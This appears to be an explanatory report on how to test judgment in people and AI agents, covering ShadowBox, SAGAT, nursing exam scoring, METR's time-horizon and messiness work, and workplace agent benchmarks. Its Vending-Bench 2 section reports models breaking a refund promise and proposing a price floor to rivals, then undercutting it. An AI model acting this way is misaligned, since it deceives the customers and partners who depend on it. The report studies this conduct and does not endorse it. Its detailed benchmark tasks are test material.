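Hintze tested this on 29 recently promoted fire lieutenants, using a panel of 14 officers. The lieutenants all worked through four scenarios in a day, but only half saw the panel's answers. On the last scenario, that half scored 86.9 for agreement with the panel, and the others scored 73.6. Hintze didn't adjust for the two groups' initial agreement with the panel.

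Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, tried the method without an instructor to lead discussion. Both worked for the company that develops ShadowBox. The trainees were US Marines, mostly aged 25 to 30, learning to deal with civilians without making enemies of them. The exercise took about three hours and had four scenarios, each with three or four decision points. In one scenario, Marines had accidentally fired into a peaceful crowd and injured three children. In another, they had to take control of an Iraqi village that contained a possibly hostile militia.

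The researchers scored only the option that each person ranked first:

$$\text{match} = \frac{\text{decision points where the person's first choice was the panel's first choice}}{\text{all decision points in the scenario}}$$

The 29 Marines who saw the panel's answers went from an average match of 0.46 on their first scenario to 0.59 on their fourth. The 31 who got no feedback finished at 0.44. The final difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.02). It is a relative advantage of 34%, although Klein and Borders put it at 28%, and in absolute terms it is about half a decision point per scenario. Twenty of the 29 improved, but eight got worse.

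In a second trial, 30 newly commissioned army officers worked through the scenarios on tablets, taking 47 minutes on average. Their match rose from 0.48 to 0.58. This trial had no comparison group, and everyone saw the scenarios in the same order, so an easier final scenario could have produced some of the gain. A weakness of the first trial is that every Marine in the feedback group came from one base, while about half of the other group came from a second, although Klein and Borders describe random assignment at each base.

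A bigger concern is that the final score measured agreement with three experts chosen partly for their views. The panel began with eight, and the researchers removed five because their answers didn't fit the approach the training was meant to teach, which was to seek civilians' trust. They had reason to do so, since the five had long combat experience but had seldom worked cooperatively with civilians, and interviews with 41 police officers and military personnel had already identified trust-building as what set the most skilled people apart. Test builders can avoid some of this problem by deciding what counts as relevant expertise before they see anyone's answers.

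In pilot studies, many of the Marines assumed that the expert panel would put security first, as their superiors did, so the researchers had to add a description of who the experts were. At each decision point, the researchers also asked participants what they would do themselves and what they thought the panel would do. Asking both questions is easy in any test of this kind, and it separates people who don't know the experts' view from those who know it and disagree.

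Klein and Borders didn't score the written reasons, so a Marine could match the panel by luck or for a bad reason. The options were also listed, so trainees didn't have to think of their own, and the story continued the same way whatever they chose. No one checked whether the trainees later treated civilians differently.

The most useful finding for test design, from related work with child protection caseworkers, is that some questions distinguish skill much better than others. When researchers asked which action to take, the caseworkers tried to follow the official guidelines. Questions about priorities, and especially about which cues to monitor, showed a much sharper difference between highly skilled and ordinary caseworkers. Situational judgment tests, which employers have long used to select staff, mostly ask about actions. A test builder who did the same could conclude that two people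 have the same judgment when they only know the same rules.

### SAGAT and the argument about freezing

Klein and Borders cite the engineer Mica Endsley's work as a model for asking about more than what a person would do. Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Her Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests a person on all three partway through a task.

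The researcher first works out what someone doing the job needs to know, usually by analysing the job's goals with experienced people. The participant then performs the task in a simulator, which freezes and blanks its displays at moments the participant can't predict. An air traffic controller might have to say which aircraft are in the sector, which two are on conflicting courses and which will leave the sector in the next few minutes, before the simulation resumes. The researcher scores the answers against the simulator's record of where everything was, so no expert panel has to judge the facts. Experts may still have to decide what counts as a threat or a conflict.

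This catches failures that the final result can hide. A controller may keep two aircraft apart by luck, without noticing that they were converging. It also shows at which level the failure occurred, since someone who knows where both aircraft are may still not see that they will meet.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in 1991 that freezing a task to question participants disrupts the awareness the questions are meant to measure. The questions may also teach participants what to watch, which would improve their performance after the first freeze. Blanking the screens during a freeze also makes the method a test of memory, but a competent controller may not bother to remember an altitude that is always on the display.

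Endsley tested the first objection with pilots in simulated air combat. She reported in 1995 that as many as three freezes in a session, lasting up to two minutes each, had no detectable effect on how well the pilots fought. This suggests that freezing has no large effect, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. Francis Durso and colleagues developed an alternative that leaves the displays visible and asks questions while the task continues. They measure how quickly the person answers, because they consider knowing where to find a fact part of being aware of it. However, answering then competes with the task for attention. Endsley compared the two approaches in a 2021 review and concluded that freezing did not generally disturb performance. She invented the freezing technique, so the conclusion would be stronger coming from someone else, but the objection has less support than its plausibility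 would suggest.

An evaluator testing an AI agent can avoid part of the dispute by copying the agent's state at the pause and questioning only the copy. The original then continues without seeing the questions.

### The nursing exam's six steps

Hospital records show why noticing a fact and grasping its importance need separate tests. Muntean cites a study in which 60% of cardiac arrests among hospital inpatients were preventable. In nearly half of those cases, staff had recorded signs of deterioration during the previous 24 hours, but nobody had acted on them. Many of these signs were basic, such as heart rate and breathing rate.

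The National Council of State Boards of Nursing, which runs the US licence exam for nurses and helped fund Muntean's review, developed a model for testing this kind of judgment in new nurses. In the model's six steps, the nurse recognises cues, analyses them, prioritises hypotheses about what is wrong, generates solutions, takes actions and evaluates the outcomes. Since April 2023, the exam has included case studies with one question for each step, and the patient's story develops as the candidate works through the questions.

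*Measuring Clinical Judgment within Nursing Practice*, a chapter in a LibreTexts online textbook, has a practice case built on the model. The case follows a patient called Toni, and the table shows the part that begins when she is 18 and newly pregnant.

| Step | Situation and question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise cues | Toni's last period was eight weeks ago. What else in her health history should the nurse review? | Her gynaecological, genetic and sexual health history and her immunisations, but not how she plans to feed the baby |
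| Analyse cues | Which facts are risk factors? | Asthma, alcohol since her last period, high blood pressure in the family and her age, but not her current medicines |
| Prioritise hypotheses | At 18 weeks, eight laboratory results arrive. Which problem comes first? | An increased risk of a neural tube defect, which affects the baby's brain or spine |
| Generate solutions | What will the doctor probably order? | An ultrasound scan |
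| Take actions | At 28 weeks, what should the nurse teach Toni about? | Counting the baby's movements, the purpose of an Rh injection, and the signs of early labour and preeclampsia |
| Evaluate outcomes | Which remark shows that the teaching worked? | Toni says she would call if she noticed fluid leaking |

Unlike a single question, an unfolding case can test whether a nurse keeps track of a fact that doesn't matter until later. Toni's laboratory results at 18 weeks, for example, show that her blood group is Rh negative. Mothers with this blood group usually need an injection at about 28 weeks to stop their immune system reacting against a baby whose blood is Rh positive. The injection is among the wrong options at 18 weeks, when the scan is more pressing, but its purpose is among the right topics at 28 weeks.

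The last question is also well designed. One of the wrong remarks is that Toni must count the baby's movements ten times a day. This sounds like the advice she received, but a mother normally counts until she has felt ten movements, so the remark shows that Toni has misunderstood it.

Many of these questions have several correct answers, and the exam gives partial credit for them in three ways. When candidates may select as many options as they like, they gain a point for each correct choice and lose one for each wrong choice, but can't fall below zero. With $c$ correct and $w$ wrong choices, the score is

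$$s = \max(0,\; c - w)$$

The question about what to teach Toni at 28 weeks has six options, four of them correct. A nurse who chose three correct topics and nothing else would score 3, while one who ticked all six would score 4 − 2 = 2. The deduction for wrong choices matters when testing language models, which can easily produce a long list that happens to contain the right items.

Questions that fix the number of choices carry no deduction, because the limit already prevents indiscriminate ticking, but guessers can still score well. Later in the case, Toni has back pains at 30 weeks, and the nurse must pick the four most important of six things to ask about. Anyone who picks four at random gets at least two right and averages 2.67 out of 4, or 67%, so that score would not be evidence of judgment.

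The third rule covers linked answers, such as when a candidate completes the sentence "The patient is at risk of ___ because of ___". The candidate earns the point only if both halves are right, so a correct conclusion with the wrong reason gets no credit. ShadowBox collected reasons without scoring them. This rule is one way to score them with little effort, but it requires choosing the possible reasons in advance.

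The exam writers have also chosen what goes into the patient's notes, and the candidate learns from the questions which kind of thinking to do next. In Simon's terms, the writers have already structured much of the problem. A language model could answer many of the questions from medical knowledge, without showing that it would have looked for the laboratory results or realised that a decision was due.

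The case also continues along the correct path whatever the candidate answers. A nurse who overlooks the neural tube result still gets the next question, about what the doctor will order, and can still earn credit for it. Because an early error doesn't lower the score on later steps, scorers can see which step a person is bad at. On a ward, though, the same nurse might never have raised the need for a scan. To measure how much harm an oversight does, a test builder has to let the mistake affect what happens next in the case.

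## What do standard agent benchmarks leave out?

Most agent benchmarks let mistakes carry forward. The agent works inside a copy of a computer system, so a file it deletes in the first minute is still missing an hour later. But the tasks are tidy in other ways, because someone has already written a clear request, gathered the files and decided how a program will check the result. METR has examined its own tasks for this tidiness and tried to measure how much it matters.

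### Why benchmark tasks are tidy

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps lasting a few seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 took people between one minute and 30 hours, and seven were research engineering problems of about eight hours each. For each model, METR fits the curve

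$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$, the model has a 50% chance of success.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as "self-contained and well-specified, with clear success criteria". One reason is the time grading takes. METR now runs each model six times on every task, or about 1,000 runs per model, and scores them with a program. When METR's engineers graded small fixes to their own code by hand, each attempt took an average of 3.5 minutes. Grading 1,000 runs at that rate would take one person about 58 hours, and longer tasks would take more time to grade. But a program can only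 grade answers in a format it was built to handle, so models have less room to produce open-ended solutions or decide what would be worth doing.

Repeated runs are also easier to compare if every run starts from the same state and nothing changes unless the agent acts. If new complaints arrived while an agent was reading the old ones, two runs of the same task could involve different problems.

Tidy tasks are also fairer to the people METR compares models with. METR pays skilled engineers to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent and no prior knowledge of the project. Kwa and colleagues tested how much that knowledge matters by giving real problems in METR's code to outside contractors and to the engineers who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Across the problems both groups attempted, the contractors took 5 to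 18 times as long. In Klein's account of expertise, this kind of familiarity lets someone recognise a problem at once. A self-contained task removes that advantage, so a two-hour time horizon means two hours of a newcomer's work. Few of the tasks penalise a single mistake, partly because collecting human times for tasks that did would cost more.

Finally, a task that a program can grade can also be used for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. Models therefore get a lot of practice on the kind of task found in benchmarks. A lead author on METR's time horizon work has pointed out that for a gradable benchmark not to overestimate real-world performance, it would have to be more realistic than the tasks AI companies use for training, which is hard to achieve.

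Most benchmark builders face these pressures, which may be why Bean and colleagues found that exact matching was common and complete real-world tasks were rare.

### METR's messiness score

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that they thought made real work harder than their tasks and would affect agents' performance. Two contractors and a researcher labelled each task, except the single-step ones, for whether it had each feature. A task's messiness score is the number of features it has. The table groups the features by the kind of difficulty they cause.

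| Difficulty | Features that each add one point |
|---|---|
| Success is unclear | A program can't do all the scoring; meeting the letter of the request isn't enough; the agent doesn't know exactly how its work will be scored, and this affects what it should do; the agent has no ready way to check its answer |
| Mistakes are costly | A resource that matters can run out; the agent can't easily return to the starting state; an early mistake could permanently lower the score; an opponent exploits weak play |
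| The situation is moving | Things change even if the agent does nothing; the agent can't easily tell which effects it caused; it has to coordinate with others or manage several processes in real time |
| The problem is unfamiliar or unsimplified | The task comes from real work, or represents it, and nobody has cut it down; the agent has to find information it couldn't have known; an unusual constraint rules out the routine solution |
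| The agent has to change itself | It must alter its own code or build itself a tool; it must make itself better at a wide range of tasks |

The list overlaps with the eight features of natural settings, though it has no item for time pressure or an organisation's rules.

The average task in the suite scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper, a common piece of professional work, would score between 9 and 15, which would make it messier than any task in the suite.

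Longer tasks tended to be messier, so the researchers predicted each task's success rate from its length, then compared the prediction with the actual rate. On the 97 mid-length tasks, the actual rate was about 8 percentage points lower, relative to the prediction, for each extra point of messiness. If two tasks take a person equally long but one scores 2 for messiness and the other 5, agents should succeed about 24 percentage points less often on the messier one. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not. This straight-line estimate can't safely be extended to the research paper, because the suite had no tasks that messy.

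Agents improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half between January 2023 and May 2025. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier tasks had slowed or levelled off.

They also warn that they chose the features partly because models seemed to struggle with them. This would make messiness look more harmful than it is, and the relationship may not hold for models released much earlier or later. The score also weights every feature equally, giving a task one point for having an opponent and one for requiring the agent to build its own tool, so the total can't show which features cause the difficulty.

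One experiment shows how hard it is to predict the effect of making a task messier. In the original task, an agent had to search a set of folders for a fact in "the AR report". For a messier version, the researchers named the folders with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names such as "final", and removed the report's name from the question. People took 53 minutes on the messier version, compared with 24 on the original. But o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, improved from 34% to 50%.

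The name in the original question had misled o1. The file was called "ARA report", and o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked through the files more broadly. In data-frame theory's terms, o1 had the wrong frame, and a search with no results should have made it question that frame. The researchers ran the two versions only about a hundred times in all, so chance could plausibly account for the 16-point difference. The logs still show a failure of judgment on a task that looks clear.

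Agents told where to find the instructions for an unfamiliar interface typically guessed the commands and read the instructions only after an error. In 16 of 32 failed runs that researchers examined, o1 abandoned the task partway, often by submitting an answer before it had looked at everything it needed. A pass-or-fail score marks these runs as failures but doesn't show that the agent stopped too early.

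### METR's measurements in 2026

The models in that analysis are now outdated. The strongest, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

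Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. According to figures from The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

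The update also added tasks that require more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR had its own researchers judge these instead of scoring them automatically, and they considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two tasks can't show how far judgment lags in general, but they are evidence that the gap hasn't closed even as time horizons have grown from hours to a week.

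The time horizon depends on how long people take to complete tasks, and Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's data on human times are too poor to support it. He estimates that each mid-length task had about three successful human attempts, many by the same people, whom METR recruited largely through its own network and paid by the hour. He also argues that specialists would reduce the times for long tasks more than for short ones, so the error would distort the trend in time horizons as well as their level.

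ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested part of Witkin's objection by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were much less stable, and an error as large as the typical difference between people would more than double or halve them. The analysis couldn't rule out that stronger engineers had attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. The objection is therefore stronger against any particular time horizon than against the trend, but the analysis doesn't fully answer it.

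Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Code that passes the tests and fails review

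METR's analysis of messiness compared different tasks. To isolate automatic scoring, it also kept the task the same and changed who graded the work.

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* reported on 18 requests from two large open-source software projects. Each request had taken the projects' maintainers, who look after the code and decide which changes to accept, an average of 1.3 hours. One was for a function that cuts text at a given position without splitting an emoji, and the person who originally wrote it also wrote 26 tests for it. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted all 18 requests without seeing the human-written tests, and its code passed those tests 38% of the time.

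METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's submissions, and none was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed all the human-written tests. The researchers judged that all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems and one didn't do its main job properly. They estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four. These estimates are rough, since the reviewers didn't maintain the projects and the average covers only four submissions. Both projects have unusually strict standards, so less demanding projects might have accepted some of the work.

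In March 2026, METR published a larger study using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automatic tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

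They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR used this figure to adjust the models' results:

$$\text{adjusted acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{share of the model's changes accepted}}{0.68}$$

A model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Maintainers rejected some changes for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, but rejected others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

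The tests were much less likely to reject good work than to accept bad work. The 31 failed changes covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found a valid solution among them for only one problem. A change therefore almost always had to pass the tests to be accepted, but passing was far from enough.

METR cautions that the agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. It doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects better instructions would fix many of the problems. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality, which suggests that the shortfall isn't permanent. METR also found that acceptance rose more slowly than automatic scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the leading model at each date.

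Giving an agent only one attempt is partly an advantage in a test of judgment. An experienced developer joining a project looks at how others document and test their code before anyone complains. If a test gives the agent feedback about its documentation and testing, it can't show whether the agent would have looked without being prompted. But people's first drafts would be a fairer comparison for the agent's single attempt than their finished work.

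Reviews like these provide the kind of evidence for construct validity that Bean and colleagues often found missing.

### Is the messy half the truer result?

Witkin argues that METR should have headlined its results on the messier half of its tasks, since METR says messier tasks are closer to real work. No model METR had tested succeeded on more than 30% of those tasks.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who reads a time horizon as the length of job an AI can take over. But the messier tasks were also longer, so agents would have done worse on them even if messiness made no difference. METR also chose the messiness features partly for their difficulty. No task scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, so even the messier half is tidier than much professional work. Results on that half are probably a better guide than results on the full suite to how agents of that period would have performed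 in real jobs, but they don't measure it directly.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's time-horizon chart with data from inside AI companies. Naam estimated time horizons for recent models from their general benchmark scores, using an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The estimates were 33 times as long as the time horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to how messy real work is, but the companies' tasks and ways of judging success may also differ from METR's, which could explain part of the gap.

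A 2026 analysis of METR's data found that almost none of the task features it examined had a clear relationship with agents' success, which would be surprising if mess were the main obstacle. The analyst had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate the tasks on about 25 features, including whether an agent could easily check its score, whether it could undo mistakes and whether the task needed new ideas. The analyst then compared these ratings with the results of four models from late 2025 and early 2026, after allowing for task length. The one exception was whether an agent could solve the task by combining methods it already knew, and this was only just statistically significant on one of three measures.

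Messiness may still hurt agents' performance. The analyst still thinks that agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, and suspects that the difference is clearer among the more varied tasks outside METR's suite. GPT-5.4 may also have rated some features badly. But the result is evidence against confident claims that one simple property, such as how easily an agent can check its answer, explains where agents do well. It also fits METR's warning that its messiness score might work less well for later models.

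More tasks of the same kind probably won't settle the question, because features such as length, novelty and unclear feedback tend to occur together. The filename experiment used a more promising method, changing a task's conditions while keeping the answer the same. Scrambling the filenames and rewording the question in separate versions would have been more informative.

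## How much of the mess do newer workplace benchmarks include?

Benchmarks can get beyond tidy tasks by using work that people have already done or asked for. Several groups built benchmarks this way in 2025 and 2026, but they kept different parts of the mess. Two use long professional projects with clear briefs, two combine short requests with untidy files, and one simulates a business that changes from day to day.

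### Real projects with clear briefs

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of work, with projects from more than 250 experts in 55 fields, from mould design to brain imaging. Many of the projects had taken the experts days or weeks. The agent has five hours and gets a task description, the input files and a virtual computer that always starts in the same state. A program then usually compares the agent's work with a hidden reference. For many tasks, the agent must first meet a basic condition. For example, when the task is to program a cutting machine, the agent scores zero if the cutting tool would collide with something, however accurate the shape.

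The experts have to specify the deliverable and how to grade it before the team accepts a project. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because there is no objective way to check the result. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the two versions move by move. This requirement makes grading reliable but excludes most of what Simon would have called ill structured.

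In the paper, the best system completed 24% of the public tasks, and none completed more than 2.6% of the hardest group. Newer models do much better, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% overall and 15.8% on the hardest group on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard. A revised version has 122 public tasks. By late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led it with 47.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 46.9%.

The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI, which developed the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety. Human graders compare the agent's work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the "automation rate" as the share of projects on which the agent's work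 is at least as good. The best rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). Claude Fable 5 achieved the 16.1% rate, followed by Opus 4.8 at 8.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic has since replaced both models.

OpenAI's GDPval also compares models with professionals. Experts from 44 occupations see a piece of work from each, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that their tasks are well-defined and relatively self-contained. They expect models that score higher to be more useful in practice, but they don't think high scores would mean that AI could take over whole occupations.

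### Short requests and untidy files

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) based *ShellBench* on what people ask their AI assistants to do. They sorted more than 10 million requests into groups and had a model describe a typical scenario for each. Developers then built 100 tasks from these scenarios and invented the files. The median request is 43 words long, and the agent typically has to search through 188 files to carry it out.

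In one task, the user asks the agent to pick a dinner spot for Zainab tonight, rule out the near-misses in a short note and name the files that settled the budget and timing. The user doesn't mention that three friends are coming or that two of them have allergies. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but according to an email it is closed for a private party. A second restaurant has a free table, but at a more distant branch, and the nearer branch can't promise food without shrimp paste. The right choice is Kesar Kitchen, which has confirmed a table for four and noted both allergies.

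Agents chose Kesar Kitchen in 828 of 846 attempts but met all nine grading criteria in only 220. Another 518 failed solely because the note left out at least one of the files the rubric required. The omission is a real error because the user asked for the files, but it is a poor measure of whether the agent can weigh conflicting evidence. Without that criterion, 87% of attempts would have passed instead of 26%.

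Another task comes closer to testing judgment. The agent has to plan around a child's school pickup between 3:45 and 4:10 pm, and if nobody can do the pickup, the plan must not include a work call. The agent failed this criterion in 76% of attempts. Some of these plans may have left the pickup out, so the agent didn't necessarily put the call first.

An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models being tested, grades 90 of the 100 tasks. The November 2026 version reported 53,100 attempts by 12 models, and the December revision reported 84,600 attempts by 19. In the revision, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9%. But Astra passed all three attempts at the same task only 48.8% of the time.

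*OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported at the launch that 51% of failures involved leaving out information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. If that is right, agents mainly struggled to use or report what they had found. Koc and colleagues are more cautious about the dinner task, because they can't tell from their counts which files an agent read or why it left one out.

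### The condo case

In DAYJOB: Tax, the agent has to work out more of what the job involves. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes 50 assignments that tax experts modeled on real work, with 1,789 files in all. In one, the client assumes its company operates only in Alabama, but a log shows its crews working in five states, so it may owe tax in the others.

In another, a client called Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024, asks whether it would be better for her taxes to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. Homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they have lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly told Anna that either date would meet this requirement.

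It didn't tell Anna that she would stop qualifying for the exclusion around the end of August 2027. If she sold then, the five-year period would start in August 2022 and include two years in which she could have lived there. Each further month of delay would remove a month of residence from the period and could make her ineligible. OpenAI's Astra missed this deadline in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus identified it in all five.

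This case separates judgment from knowledge unusually well. The agent had the dates and had already applied the rule that creates the deadline, but it didn't consider what would happen if the sale were delayed. That risk was worth mentioning, even though both of Anna's dates leave at least seven months to spare. An adviser can't mention every remote risk, but buyers do pull out of property sales, and a single sentence would have warned Anna about a potentially large tax bill.

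One example that Surge AI chose for its announcement isn't enough to rank the two models. Opus 5.5 also told a separating couple that they weren't legally married, which Surge AI describes as an unverified assumption, and based its advice about their retirement accounts on it.

Experts wrote grading criteria for each assignment, covering the calculations, the supporting evidence and the problems a client should hear about. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. When Surge AI published the benchmark in October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate at 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 9.6% and Opus 5.5 at 9.2%.

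Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that models lack skills its experts could help teach. Parsewave, which helped build ShellBench, also makes training tasks for AI companies. These interests don't make the results wrong, but they are a reason to check whether the criteria are fair, as well as how many attempts fail them.

### A business that keeps changing

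In all these benchmarks, the files change only if the agent changes them. In Vending-Bench 2, by the testing company Andon Labs, the situation also changes without the agent's doing. The agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, some suppliers act against the agent's interests, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs designed the simulation drawing on its experience of letting AI models run real vending machine businesses. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

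In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In a later version, three models ran competing machines and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 won with an average of $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and then undercut it. All of these balances are well below the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs has estimated a good strategy would make in the year.

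A high balance doesn't necessarily show good judgment. Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". A real shopkeeper who did this could lose customers or face complaints. But the agent's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, so it is hard to say whether the model judged badly or did what it was told.

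### The benchmarks against the eight features

The table shows which of Orasanu and Connolly's eight features of natural settings each of the five benchmarks includes. "Present" means a feature shapes the typical task, and "partial" means it appears in a weaker form or only in some tasks. GDPval isn't included, but its results would look much like the Remote Labor Index's because it is also a set of self-contained projects.

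| Feature | Agents' Last Exam | Remote Labor Index | ShellBench | DAYJOB: Tax | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-structured problems | Absent | Partial | Partial | Present | Partial |
| Uncertain, changing environments | Absent | Absent | Partial | Partial | Present |
| Shifting, ill-defined or competing goals | Absent | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Action and feedback loops | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Present |
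| Time stress | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| High stakes | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Multiple players | Absent | Absent | Partial | Partial | Present |
| Organisational goals and norms | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent |

Ill-structured problems were the hardest feature to rate. The Remote Labor Index gets "partial" because freelance briefs describe what the client wants, but there is no definite test of whether a drawing is good enough. Vending-Bench 2 has a definite goal but leaves the agent to work out how to reach it. Agents' Last Exam gets "absent" because its rules for accepting tasks exclude most work without a checkable result, though there are some exceptions, such as a task to find out why a payment system is failing.

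ShellBench and DAYJOB get "partial" for uncertainty because their records conflict or have gaps but don't change by themselves. Every agent that uses a computer gets some feedback, if only an error message, so the table counts feedback only when the agent can see how well the work itself is going, for example by running a simulation or testing a web page it has built.

No real person loses anything if an agent fails one of these tests. "Partial" for high stakes means that a mistake would be serious in the story and the scoring takes it into account, as with the cutting tool or Anna's taxes. All the benchmarks except Vending-Bench 2 require the agent to respect some professional or social norms, but none typically places it inside an organisation whose policies obstruct the task. Koc and colleagues list several other benchmarks that do, grading an agent on whether it follows written company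 rules.

Untidy records are becoming more common in benchmarks. Koc and colleagues compared 27 benchmarks and found five in which every task starts in a large, realistic workspace with files the agent doesn't need. All five date from 2026, which suggests that benchmarks have only recently begun to include this kind of mess, though the definition is strict and ShellBench's own team applied it.

Changing environments are still rare. Besides Vending-Bench 2, the clearest case in the comparison is Gaia2, a set of 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone whose contents keep changing while the agent works. Such changes make runs harder to compare. Vending-Bench 2 averages over five runs, which reduces the effect of luck but costs more.

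Other people appear in many tasks, but usually only in documents. The agent can read messages from Zainab's friends, who have different needs, but they never change their minds or object to its choice. The suppliers and rivals in Vending-Bench 2 do respond, and in one *WildClawBench* task the agent negotiates meeting times over several rounds of email. Real people can be more inventive. When Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small shop in its office, employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

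Real time pressure is the rarest feature. Zainab needs a restaurant tonight, but an agent that takes an hour to choose one scores the same as one that takes a minute. The five-hour limit in Agents' Last Exam mainly controls costs, and only 3.8% of runs reach it. Vending-Bench 2 charges fees every simulated day, so the agent has to act before its money runs out, but the score doesn't directly depend on how long the model thinks. Gaia2 may come closer, since a slow agent could act on outdated information.

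### Difficulty without mess

Agents don't do best on the tidiest benchmarks, which suggests that mess isn't the main reason for low scores. The best result is 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index, which lacks five of the eight features, and 62.5% on ShellBench, which lacks only two. The comparison is rough because the dates, models and standards differ, but it shows that a low score can have other causes. For example, many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require an agent to produce professional video, audio or 3D models, which is hard however clear the brief is.

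The strictness of the scoring also matters. Suppose an agent has the same chance $p$ of meeting each of $n$ criteria, and that success on one doesn't affect the others. Its chance of meeting all of them is

$$P(\text{pass}) = p^n$$

The median ShellBench task has about eight criteria. If failures were independent, an agent that met each criterion 94% of the time would pass only 61% of such tasks. Real failures tend to occur together, so this isn't an estimate for any particular model, but it shows how an agent can get most of its work right and still have a pass rate in the low sixties. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has a similar gap. In an earlier ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon fully completed 45.9% of tasks but scored 77.4% with partial credit.

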